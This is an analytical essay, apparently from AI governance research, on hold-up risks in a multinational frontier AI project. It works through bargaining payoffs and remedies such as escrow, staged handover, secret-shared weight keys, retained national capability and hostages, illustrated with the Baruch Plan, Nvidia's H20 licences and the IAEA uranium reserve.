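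The dispute does not meet the test for hold-up. Anthropic had not given up other customers to work for the Pentagon, and the contract was small for a company with billions of dollars in computing commitments, so it could afford to refuse and did. The designation was closer to the threats in Nash's later theory, in which one side accepts some harm to itself to make the other worse off. The threat did not produce a settlement, perhaps because the two sides could not easily compromise on autonomous weapons.

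The Pentagon also feared dependence, and the appeals court accepted its central point that it need not depend on a supplier whose limits on use could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). A military that relies on an AI model has to trust whoever trains and updates it, even after delivery, and members of a joint project would have to trust the host in the same way. If the project had a monopoly on frontier AI, its members could not turn to other suppliers as the Pentagon could.

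Anthropic is more exposed to the companies that supply its computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for computing. That could reduce its profits if sales slow, but it is an ordinary business risk unless a supplier uses the contracts to demand more.

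### States that rely on foreign chips and clouds

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls hurt Chinese developers because they had built their software around American chips. But this was not a case of hold-up, because the United States had never agreed to keep supplying the chips, and its aim was to slow China down, not to charge it more.

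Friendly countries have also faced the threat of such controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, including Poland and Switzerland, and exempted only a small group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. If the caps had taken effect, a country that had planned its data centres around American chips would have had no contract with the US government under which to contest them.

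Renting chips instead of buying them makes a customer more dependent on the supplier. Chinese companies could get around the 2022 controls by renting chips in data centres abroad, but the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including email. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. This was not hold-up, because Microsoft had not asked for better terms, but it shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a service.

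The American government's treatment of Nvidia was much closer to hold-up. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip specifically for China, within the export limits of the time. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for chips and materials it could not easily use elsewhere. In August President Trump said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences, and had settled for 15%.

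Nvidia was in the position of the printing-press owner in Klein and colleagues' example. It had already made chips that it could sell nowhere else, and giving up even half the revenue from them would have been better than scrapping them. But it would stop making new chips if the government's share exceeded its profit margin. The case fails the test only because the government had never agreed to keep the export limits unchanged. It is uncertain how much the government gained, since it was slow to write rules for collecting the money and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

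### Ukraine, Starlink and American intelligence

Ukraine's armed forces rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy rejected a first proposal in talks over the country's critical minerals. Musk called the report false, and Ukraine kept its access.

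The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing in early March, days after Trump and Zelenskyy argued in front of reporters at the White House. It resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The two countries signed a minerals agreement on 30 April. The agreement dropped Trump's earlier demand that Ukraine repay past American aid, so Ukraine got better terms than those first proposed, despite its dependence on the United States.

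Ukraine meets three of the four conditions. Its forces had trained and planned around Starlink and American intelligence, no treaty guaranteed either, and the United States wanted concessions. Ukraine does not meet the fourth condition, because accepting American help had not made its alternatives worse. It had not given up a satellite network or an intelligence service of its own in return for that help.

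These disputes are good evidence that governments and companies will use a partner's dependence as leverage, sometimes within weeks. They are weaker evidence about a member that dismantles its AI programme, because none of the parties had closed a frontier programme under a joint agreement. Microsoft and Anthropic could resist because they still had computing, staff or other customers, while A in the running example would have much less to resist with.

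## Escrow, staged handover and payment in advance

Part of A's problem in the running example is that it dismantles its programme at the start, but B shares the project's value later. The members could change the order so that B pays first or A gives up its programme in steps. They could also leave assets with a third party, which would hand them to A if B broke the agreement.

### Payment in advance

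If B reopens the terms after A has dismantled its programme, A gets 27.5. A could have made 30 alone, so it will join only if B pays it at least 2.5 in advance. An advance payment of 12.5 would bring A's total to the 40 that B originally promised. The agreement could then set the later shares at 27.5 for A and 72.5 for B. B would have no reason to reopen these terms, because renegotiation would produce the same shares, and B would still have 60 after the advance payment.

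A could take the 12.5 and then stall. As long as A's programme still works, A can get 40 in a renegotiation, which would bring its total to 52.5. B would have 47.5, less than the 50 it could make alone. A could blame the delay on its parliament or a shortage of inspectors, and B might take a long time to be sure that A was stalling.

A smaller payment would expose B less. Any payment between 2.5 and 10 leaves each member at least as well off as it would be alone, whether B reopens the terms or A stalls. With a payment of 6, for example, A gets 33.5 if B reopens the terms, and B gets 54 if A stalls. But the range depends on forecasts. In the earlier case where the project's value doubled, A stood to lose 27.5 in a renegotiation, far more than a payment of 6 would cover. Money also would not make up for losing a say in the AI's goals.

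In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a technology race in which the leader wants a laggard to drop out. They argued that a lump sum fails unless someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments also fail, because once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to resume the race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

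Their solution is for the leader to share technology with the laggard. This keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. In the running example, technology that kept A's disagreement payoff at 10 or more would guarantee A at least 30 in a renegotiation. Stafford and Trager found that such bargains can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, the gap between leader and laggard must be neither too small nor too large.

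One precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Both the treaty and alliances help to explain this, though some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology. The line between safe and dangerous technology may be harder to draw in AI, because the methods that make a model useful for research can also make it useful for building the next model.

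### Handing over in steps

A could dismantle its capability in five steps instead of all at once. Each step would lower its disagreement payoff by 5, and so its share in a renegotiation by 2.5, and B could pay A 2.5 after each one. If B failed to pay, A would stop, having lost 2.5 instead of 12.5. If B paid before each step, the risk of losing 2.5 would fall on B instead.

B could also match each of A's steps. If B gave up 5 of its disagreement payoff each time A did, the shares in a renegotiation would return to 40 and 60 after every pair of steps. Whoever moved first would be 2.5 worse off until the other followed.

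The last step is a problem in either case. Once A has taken its fifth step, B has nothing more to wait for and can keep the final payment. If A expects this, it won't take the fifth step. The fourth step then becomes the last one, and A won't take that either, for the same reason. In strict theory, A therefore takes no steps at all. In practice, B might well keep its word to protect its reputation when only 2.5 is at stake, even if it would break it for 12.5.

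Real steps are also unlikely to be equal. If a country shuts down its older data centres first, it initially loses little of its ability to train a frontier model. Suppose each of the first four steps lowers A's disagreement payoff by 1. In the fifth, A closes its last large cluster and deletes its weights, which lowers the payoff from 26 to 5. The fifth step alone then reduces A's share in a renegotiation by 10.5. If frontier training requires some minimum number of chips, the members may be unable to split this step into smaller ones. In Fearon's model, a sudden shift of this kind makes a state fight rather than concede.

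### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with raw materials. The system would come into effect in stages. According to the speech text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and penalties for violators were in place. No country could veto those penalties. Baruch argued that before giving up a winning weapon, a country needed "more than words to reassure it".

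American planners wanted a staged handover partly because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union still had a large army. If the scheme broke down halfway, the operating plants would still be in the United States.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal, which reversed the order. It would "provide for destruction of existing stores of atomic weapons", as quoted in a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. An agreement on controls would come afterwards, and the Soviet side acknowledged that nobody could guarantee it. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and then trust the United States to destroy its bombs, while the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs and then trust the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. More stages would not have helped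 much, because the United States would have kept its advantage until it gave up its last few bombs and the means to make more.

In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

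According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch had come to believe that America, as the only country with the bomb, could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". One would expect a member that gives up its main asset last to bargain this way. But a better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up.

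The last step would be harder in an AI agreement. Inspectors could have counted bombs and watched the plants that made them, but they could not be sure that a country had deleted every copy of its model weights.

### What A could leave in escrow

Escrow means leaving an asset with a third party, or under a shared lock, until agreed conditions are met. Money is the simplest case. B could deposit 12.5 with a neutral bank, which would pay A once inspectors confirmed that A had dismantled its programme. This would prevent A from taking the money and stalling, and B from refusing to pay.

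A could also deposit the means to start again. Suppose getting them back would restore its disagreement payoff to 20. In a renegotiation, A would get (100 + 20 − 50)/2 = 35 instead of 27.5. That is less than the 40 B promised but more than the 30 A could have made alone. Even if A were unsure of getting the deposit back, it should join if it put the chance at one in three or more, because its disagreement payoff would then average at least 10, which is enough to get it 30 in a renegotiation.

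The possible deposits differ in how quickly A could use them and how well they keep:

| Deposit | Use to A on release | How well it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can train or run models once A has a site with power | Operators replace them every three to six years |
| Copy of the weights | Can run at once on suitable chips | Falls behind within months without updates |
| Designs and training code | Help A to rebuild sooner | Lose value as methods improve |
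| Money | Buys chips and staff, if anyone will sell | Keeps its value apart from inflation |

If the deposit lost half its value each year, it would restore A's disagreement payoff only to about 14 after six months and to 10 after a year. In a renegotiation, A would then get about 32 after six months and 30 after a year. The project would therefore have to add new weights and code to the deposit regularly. A host that planned to reopen the terms might stop supplying them, so the agreement could treat a missed update as grounds for releasing the deposit. An outsider could verify a missed update more easily than whether the host had given A's researchers slow machines.

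Choosing who can release the deposit is difficult. If B has to consent, the deposit is almost worthless to A. If A can take it back whenever it likes, B may end up sharing the project with a potential rival, and other members may worry that a second frontier programme will restart the race. An arbitrator could decide, but might take months.

When the deposit is released also matters. Suppose B can earn 40 from the shared system during a dispute and A can earn nothing, so A settles for 30. Under the outside-option principle, a deposit worth 20 that A receives only after leaving the project makes no difference, because A would rather stay for 30. If A can use the deposit during the dispute, it settles for (100 + 20 − 40)/2 = 40.

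### A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a reserve that works on a similar principle. A country without enrichment plants depends on foreign suppliers for reactor fuel, and one of them might cut it off. The agency therefore keeps 90 tonnes of its own low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve opened in October 2019 and was full by that December. It could power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA.

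A country can buy from the reserve only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get the uranium on the market or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and no safeguards problem under consideration by the agency's board. The IAEA points out that countries don't have to give up enrichment to qualify. The reserve therefore makes dependence on outside suppliers safer without requiring it. Russia and the United States keep reserves of their own.

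The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country had asked for any of the uranium when the plant's operator described the reserve to the press. The reserve may have discouraged suppliers from making threats, or the market may have worked without it. The reserve's rules exclude some of the countries most likely to need it, since a country in a dispute over its nuclear programme may lose both its supplier and its right to buy from the reserve.

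Kazakhstan may be asked to hold a more sensitive deposit. In May it signalled it was willing to take Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Iran would still have to agree to give up the stockpile.

An AI reserve could offer computing time and a recent model to any member that the host cut off. It would cost much more to maintain than a uranium reserve, because uranium stored in 2019 is still good reactor fuel, but an AI model stored then would be almost useless today. The custodian would also have to resist pressure from the strongest member, and might itself ask for something before releasing the deposit. Hart and Moore object to giving an outsider control because it adds another party to bargain with, and their objection applies here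 too.

### Dividing the key to the weights

Members can avoid relying on one custodian by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among themselves. With threshold secret sharing, any group of a chosen size can recover the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 4, and calculates points on the line y = 7 + 4x. The first member receives the value at x = 1, which is 11. The second receives 15 and the third 19. Two points determine a line, so the first and third members can work out that it rises by 4 at each step and that its value at x = 0 is 7, the key. The first member alone can't work this out, because many lines pass through 11 at x = 1. Real systems use much larger numbers, and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that one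 member's value gives no clue to the key. The computer can require six members instead of two by using a curve that takes six points to determine.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests this method, known as Shamir's Secret Sharing, for MacAskill's plan. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. With nine founders, any six could unlock them and any four could block this. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine parts, so it would need five other founders to agree. This is the plan's safeguard against an American takeover of the data centres.

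The same rule would let six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without the United States, and they would have half of the project's compute on their territory. The American government might object. Four founders could also refuse to unlock a new model until the rest gave them better terms, so the safeguard would create a new opportunity for hold-up. Requiring all nine to agree would let any single founder do the same.

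Dividing the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and the machines that run the model need them decrypted. The host's machines would also have produced the weights, so the host could copy them before anyone encrypted them. The method is therefore most useful for a finished model that is waiting for approval, and less useful for one in daily commercial use.

### When the holders might collude

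Founders with enough parts of the key could also unlock the weights in secret. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, worked out how valuable a secret can be before its holders gain by colluding. In their model, k holders must combine their parts, each has a probability p of leaving evidence, and each pays a penalty C if anyone detects the breach. They share the secret's value equally if nobody does. The secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

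k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k

If p is 20% and two holders are enough, the secret is safe as long as it is worth less than about 1.1 times the penalty each holder faces. If six are needed, the limit rises to about 17 times the penalty, because each holder gets a smaller share of the value and the group is more likely to leave evidence. Protecting a secret worth 100 would therefore take a penalty per holder of about 89 if two are needed, or about 6 if six are needed.

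Governments would probably be harder to deter than the key holders in the model, which are companies running secure computers that can record attempts to break into them. Six governments could combine their parts of a key without leaving such a record. Punishing six of nine founders would also be difficult, especially if the AI they had unlocked gave them a decisive lead.

### Releasing a secret and its payment together

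Stephenson and colleagues were mainly interested in a different form of hold-up, in which an inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea can use it without paying. Their example was John Harrison, an English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and then struggled for decades to collect the reward.

Their proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs programs without letting anyone outside, including the computer's owner, see the data. Inside it, the seller's AI agent shows the invention to the buyer's AI agent, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the release as a single bound transaction, so neither side has to go first.

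Suppose A has a training method that would be worth 16 to B, and A could make 4 from it alone. Without protection, A keeps the method secret and makes 4. Inside the secure system, the two agents split the gain of 12 equally, so B pays A 10 and gains 6. The agents may make mistakes, but the buyer can limit its agent's budget and the seller's agent can reject low offers. In one example, a budget limit let the buyer's agent make payment errors 50% larger before the buyer's expected profit fell to zero.

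Using secure computers would help with staged handovers of knowledge, because A could sell its methods one at a time and be paid the moment it revealed each one. It would help less with dismantling, because a secure computer can delete its own copy of a file but can't prove that A has no other copy. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes extract data from such systems, and they recommend revealing only part of any secret too valuable for the hardware to protect. A host would have an advantage as an attacker because the machines are in its own building.

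### A data centre that every member trusts

Running a whole AI model under shared control would require a data centre that all the members believed could not leak their secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) called such infrastructure "a tall order". Nvidia's chips already have a secure mode that could restrict a machine to code approved by all sides, but Scher and Thiergart thought existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Members would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips.

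One option they discussed is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about physical inspections, which can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors living at the site could count the chips, check the cables and watch for unauthorised copying. They could warn A that the host was preparing to take over the data centre, perhaps early enough for A to claim its deposit, but the host could still order them to leave.

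## Keeping part of one's own capability

A deposit in escrow protects A only if someone releases it. A would depend less on others if it kept part of its programme.

With B's disagreement payoff at 50, A's share in a renegotiation is 25 plus half of A's own disagreement payoff. Keeping capability worth 10 is therefore enough to secure the 30 that A could have made alone. To be sure of the 40 that B promised, A would have to keep all of its capability, worth 30.

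A has to keep more if its own programme takes resources from the project. Suppose that each unit that A keeps, beyond the 5 it would have anyway, reduces the project's value by half a unit, because chips kept at home can't be used in the shared data centre. A then needs a disagreement payoff of 15, which lowers the project's value to 95 and gives A (95 + 15 − 50)/2 = 30. If each unit reduced the project's value by a full unit, keeping more would not raise A's share. A should therefore keep resources that the project can spare.

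A retained capability also loses value as it ages. If it loses half its value every year without updates, A would have to start with 40 to have 10 left after two years. A never had that much, so it has to keep updating whatever it retains. Under the outside-option principle, A also has to keep the programme running, as with the standby programme earlier.

B could give up more instead. If A keeps only 5 and B's disagreement payoff falls from 50 to 45, A again gets 30. If B's payoff falls to 25, A gets 40. B gets 70 from the project whether A keeps 5 more or B gives up 5, but if the project collapses, the members would have 60 between them under the first arrangement and 50 under the second. Members who mostly fear a collapse should therefore let A keep more, while those who mostly fear that somebody will build a dangerous AI alone should ask B to give up more. B will probably resist.

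### What a member can keep

Of the capabilities A could keep, models go out of date fastest. A has little need to store its own, because it can download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, but these might stop being available. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models that become dangerous enough. They also note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses. A joint project could reduce the supply further if the strongest developers all stopped training models outside it. New frontier models would then become open only when the project released them, which requires a two-thirds vote in MacAskill's plan.

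Chips last three to six years, but they can lose their competitive value sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the project's computing grew at that rate, a party that kept chips equal to a tenth of it would have only a fiftieth as much as the project a year later. Under the MIRI draft, which stops everyone from scaling up, the same chips would hold their relative value for longer.

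Researchers stay useful only while they practise. They may also be the only asset that gains value during membership, because people whom A rotates through the project will return knowing its current methods, as Britain's scientists did after Los Alamos. The MIRI draft would prevent this by restricting frontier research itself. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and want governments to interview these people to check that they are not doing it.

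A building with a grid connection outlasts several generations of chips, and keeping one can save A years in a restart. In the meantime, A can use it for ordinary computing.

The legal right to restart doesn't become outdated, but a country can make little use of it without chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to a country that left. The council could also cap world production of AI chips so that no member could stockpile enough to restart quickly after withdrawing.

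If A can keep only a few of these, a powered site and a rotating staff look like the best choices, as long as A also has a dependable source of chips.

### What the proposed limits would allow

The draft treaties' training thresholds limit the total number of operations in a run, while the MIRI draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside inspected sites limits how fast a run can go there. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that are busy half the time. The table applies their assumptions to runs of different sizes.

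| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run without approval, MIRI draft | 10^22 | 7 days | 1 |
| Largest further training of an older model, MIRI draft | 10^23 | 73 days | 12 |
| Largest new run, MIRI draft | 10^24 | 2 years | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 10^25 | 20 years | 1,200 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 60,000 |
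| Largest run without approval, MacAskill's plan | 10^27 | 2,000 years | 120,000 |

The DeepSeek figure is a rough calculation. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text). *The Gap Closes Again*, by trilogyai, reports that the model uses 49 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

Under the MIRI draft, a member could not train a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it could run one on sixteen H100s without inspectors. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's size as 865 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that a larger open model, Kimi K3, appeared in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. At the same number of bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1,500 gigabytes, so it would not fit.

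Sixteen chips could serve only a small number of users. A member would need its larger, inspected clusters to keep an economy supplied with AI, but it would not fully control them. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve its medium-sized training runs in writing. The draft also allows for mechanisms to let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

MacAskill's limit would leave a member much more capability. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half the compute a member could use without asking. The frontier may since have passed the limit. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. A member could still train a model close to the largest in existence if it could afford the chips. At the price Scher and colleagues cite, 120,000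 H100s would cost nearly $4 billion.

This allowance would lose value if it stayed fixed. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 25 times bigger after two years. The member's own models would still improve as methods improved, but they would fall further behind the project's. MacAskill also wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

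Both limits can change after signing. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds in an emergency, with immediate effect for 30 days, and the United States and China could then keep the change in place. In MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, the United States could apparently change the threshold alone. A member that relies on retained capacity for protection should therefore ask for a veto over any cut in its allowance.

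### Insurance and breakout

The main objection to retained capacity is that A could use it to break out, that is, to race to acquire a dangerous capability before the others can stop it. B cannot easily tell whether A plans to do this, and A's plans may change with its government.

In principle, the right amount of capability for A to keep depends on how long A can manage without the shared AI and how long the other members need to organise a response to a breakout. If A can manage for a year and the others need six months, a programme that A could restart in six to 12 months would protect A without letting it break out before the others could respond. If A could manage for only three months, any programme quick enough to protect it would be too quick for the others to respond to.

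One partial solution is to let A keep the means to run AI but not to train it. A could then survive a cut-off, though it would slowly fall behind. The same chips can do both, but training needs much faster connections between them, and the MIRI draft would allow inspectors to restrict those connections. The solution works only while the models A can run are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could do catastrophic harm, or do much of the work of developing better AI, a treaty would have to control its use as well.

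Strategists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1995 the American political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual arsenals", in which states would ban assembled weapons but keep the parts and skills to rebuild them. Under his scheme, no state could launch a nuclear attack at short notice, and disarming would be safe because a state that thought of cheating would know that the others could rearm.

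Tristan Volpe's 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* examined how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran bargained with nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb without having one. It found that more capacity did not always bring more leverage. A state with too little could not credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one with too much could not credibly promise to stop. States had the most leverage around the point where they became able to produce the material for a bomb. In the running example, B may similarly doubt A's promises if A keeps nearly all of its own capability.

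In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but it kept its existing reactor and spent fuel, under inspection. In late 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea restarted the reactor within a few months and tested a bomb in 2006. Keeping the reactor had protected North Korea against the loss of the deal, but had also given it a quick route to a bomb.

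Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, warned in 2009 about a world in which every former nuclear power could rearm. In that world, any crisis could start a race to rearm, because the first country to finish a few bombs could coerce or attack the others. Each country would therefore have plans to rebuild its weapons at once and to strike the others' facilities first.

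Mazarr and Schelling disagree mainly about how much finishing second matters. A state that rebuilds its bombs a month late may still deter an attack if it survives that month. With AI, a month could matter more if the leader can use its systems to speed up its research. That favours Schelling's view, especially under the MIRI draft, where nobody would be ahead when a race began. In MacAskill's plan, a member that broke out would start behind a project that already had better models and more chips, so letting members keep some capacity is less dangerous. However, if the host broke out with the project's data centres, A's small programme would do little to stop it.

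### A joint fallback for weaker members

Few countries could afford a useful programme of their own, but several might share one. Suppose A is a group of three countries that could make 1 each alone but 15 together, because one makes chip equipment, another has researchers and the third has cheap electricity. If they bargain as a group but would have to work separately if talks failed, they get (100 + 3 − 50)/2 = 26.5 in a renegotiation. If they could run a joint programme instead, they get (100 + 15 − 50)/2 = 32.5.

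The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield considered a fallback like this for America's allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield favoured a US-led project but thought the allies might have a credible alternative if it excluded them. They could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip supply chain, British and Canadian talent, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if their project could not compete, withholding these resources would slow the American project relative to China's.

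Belfield called this very much a second-best option and saw a serious weakness in it. The East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubted that they could provide that protection themselves or get it from Britain or France. Britain's uranium gave it limited leverage in 1948 for much the same reason.

Abecassis and colleagues were more optimistic in a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argued that middle-sized economies could build frontier models together and would gain negotiating power even if they never took the lead. Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, they counted 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If the 79,000 worked together as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume, they could complete a training run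 of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. The European Union also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

Keeping up would cost more every year. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them now work in America and would have to move. The largest difficulty is that most of the chips would come from American companies. If the US government stopped the sales during a dispute, the coalition's fallback would shrink just when its members needed it.

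MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. But this leverage, like the threat to build an "Airbus for AGI", would fade once they joined. For lasting protection, the treaty would have to let the coalition keep its own data centres and continue training models together.

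### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is testing a way for participants to train a model together while each keeps its own version. In Project Tapestry, which it launched in April, each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a central hub. The hub merges the updates and returns an improved model, which each participant can adapt into a version that it fully owns.

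A participant that left after a dispute would keep its data, its computers and the latest merged model. Its disagreement payoff would therefore fall gradually as the shared model improved without it, rather than all at once.

The first trials, which finished on 1 September, linked sites in India, Australia and the United States. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that when a site dropped out, the others kept training with the latest update they had. But with the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Sites that want the best shared model must therefore exchange updates often, which also means they would lose more from a break.

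The members did not benefit equally. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If this pattern persists in larger runs, the strongest participants may see little reason to stay.

Project Tapestry is still far from providing a frontier model to fall back on. Its autumn work was meant to extend training from two sites to many, and under its roadmap the project would train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners can find enough compute, data and money.

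## Mutual hostages and shared infrastructure

Keeping part of its own programme makes A less dependent on B, while a hostage from B gives B more to lose by breaking the agreement. In economics, a hostage is something of value that a party pledges and loses if it breaks its promise.

Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that hostages support trade when one side has to make a specialised investment. Suppose a supplier can make a machine with ordinary equipment for 80. Alternatively, it could spend 30 on specialised equipment and then make the machine for another 40, but the equipment would be worthless if the buyer cancelled. A price of 70 covers both costs only if the buyer takes delivery. The supplier therefore asks for a hostage worth 30, which it keeps if the buyer cancels.

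The supplier then breaks even whatever the buyer does, and the buyer makes better decisions. Without the hostage, the buyer would cancel whenever the machine was worth less than 70 to it, even though the equipment is in place and finishing the job costs only 40. With the hostage, cancelling costs the buyer 30, so it cancels only if the machine is worth less than 40. Ellman (2005), in *Specificity Revisited*, compared this reasoning to an army burning the bridges behind it so that it has to fight on.

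### How large the hostage must be

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) surveys research on a simple trust game that fits the running example. A decides whether to join, then B decides whether to keep the terms. A expects B to reopen them, so A stays out, and both do worse than if A had joined and B had kept the terms.

Now suppose B can post a hostage before A decides, and B loses the hostage only if it reopens the terms. B will keep the terms if the hostage is worth more to it than the 12.5 it would gain by reopening them. B has a reason to post the hostage, because otherwise A won't join and B will get 50 instead of 60. If B thinks it has only an even chance of losing the hostage when it reopens the terms, the hostage must be worth more than 25 to B.

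B might also lose the hostage without doing anything wrong, for example if A mistook a power failure for a deliberate cut-off. Raub's survey describes a model in which this possibility limits the value of the hostage anyone will post. Suppose B always loses the hostage if it reopens the terms, and has a 10% chance of losing it by mistake if it keeps to them. The hostage must then be worth at least 13.9 to deter B, but no more than 100, or B's expected loss would exceed the 10 it gains from cooperation. If the chance of a mistake is 40%, the range shrinks to 20.8 to 25. Above about 44%, no hostage is both large enough to deter B and small enough for B to post.

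The hostage's effect also depends on when B forfeits it. A might be willing to take it only if the talks failed, not merely because B had asked for new terms. B could then make its demand without forfeiting the hostage, which would help A only by lowering B's disagreement payoff. The hostage would have to be worth 25 to B, twice as much as before, to give A (100 + 5 − 25)/2 = 40. If it were worth 40 to B, A would get 47.5 and would itself have a reason to reopen the terms.

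A hostage can also reveal B's intentions. In Raub's example, an employee who buys a house near a new job shows that he doesn't expect to leave soon, since moving there is less of a sacrifice for someone with no other offers. Similarly, a host gives up little by building data centres abroad if it expects to keep the terms, and more if it plans to renegotiate them. If B refuses to build abroad, A could therefore learn something about B's plans.

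### Why the holder should not want the hostage too much

Parisi (2017) distinguishes a hostage from collateral, which both sides value about equally. A hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. Williamson illustrated this with a besieged king who must hand over one of his daughters and chooses the "ugly princess", because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi applies the same reasoning to generous severance pay. It can reassure an employee who has learned skills useful only to one firm, but if the payment is too attractive, the employee may try to get dismissed.

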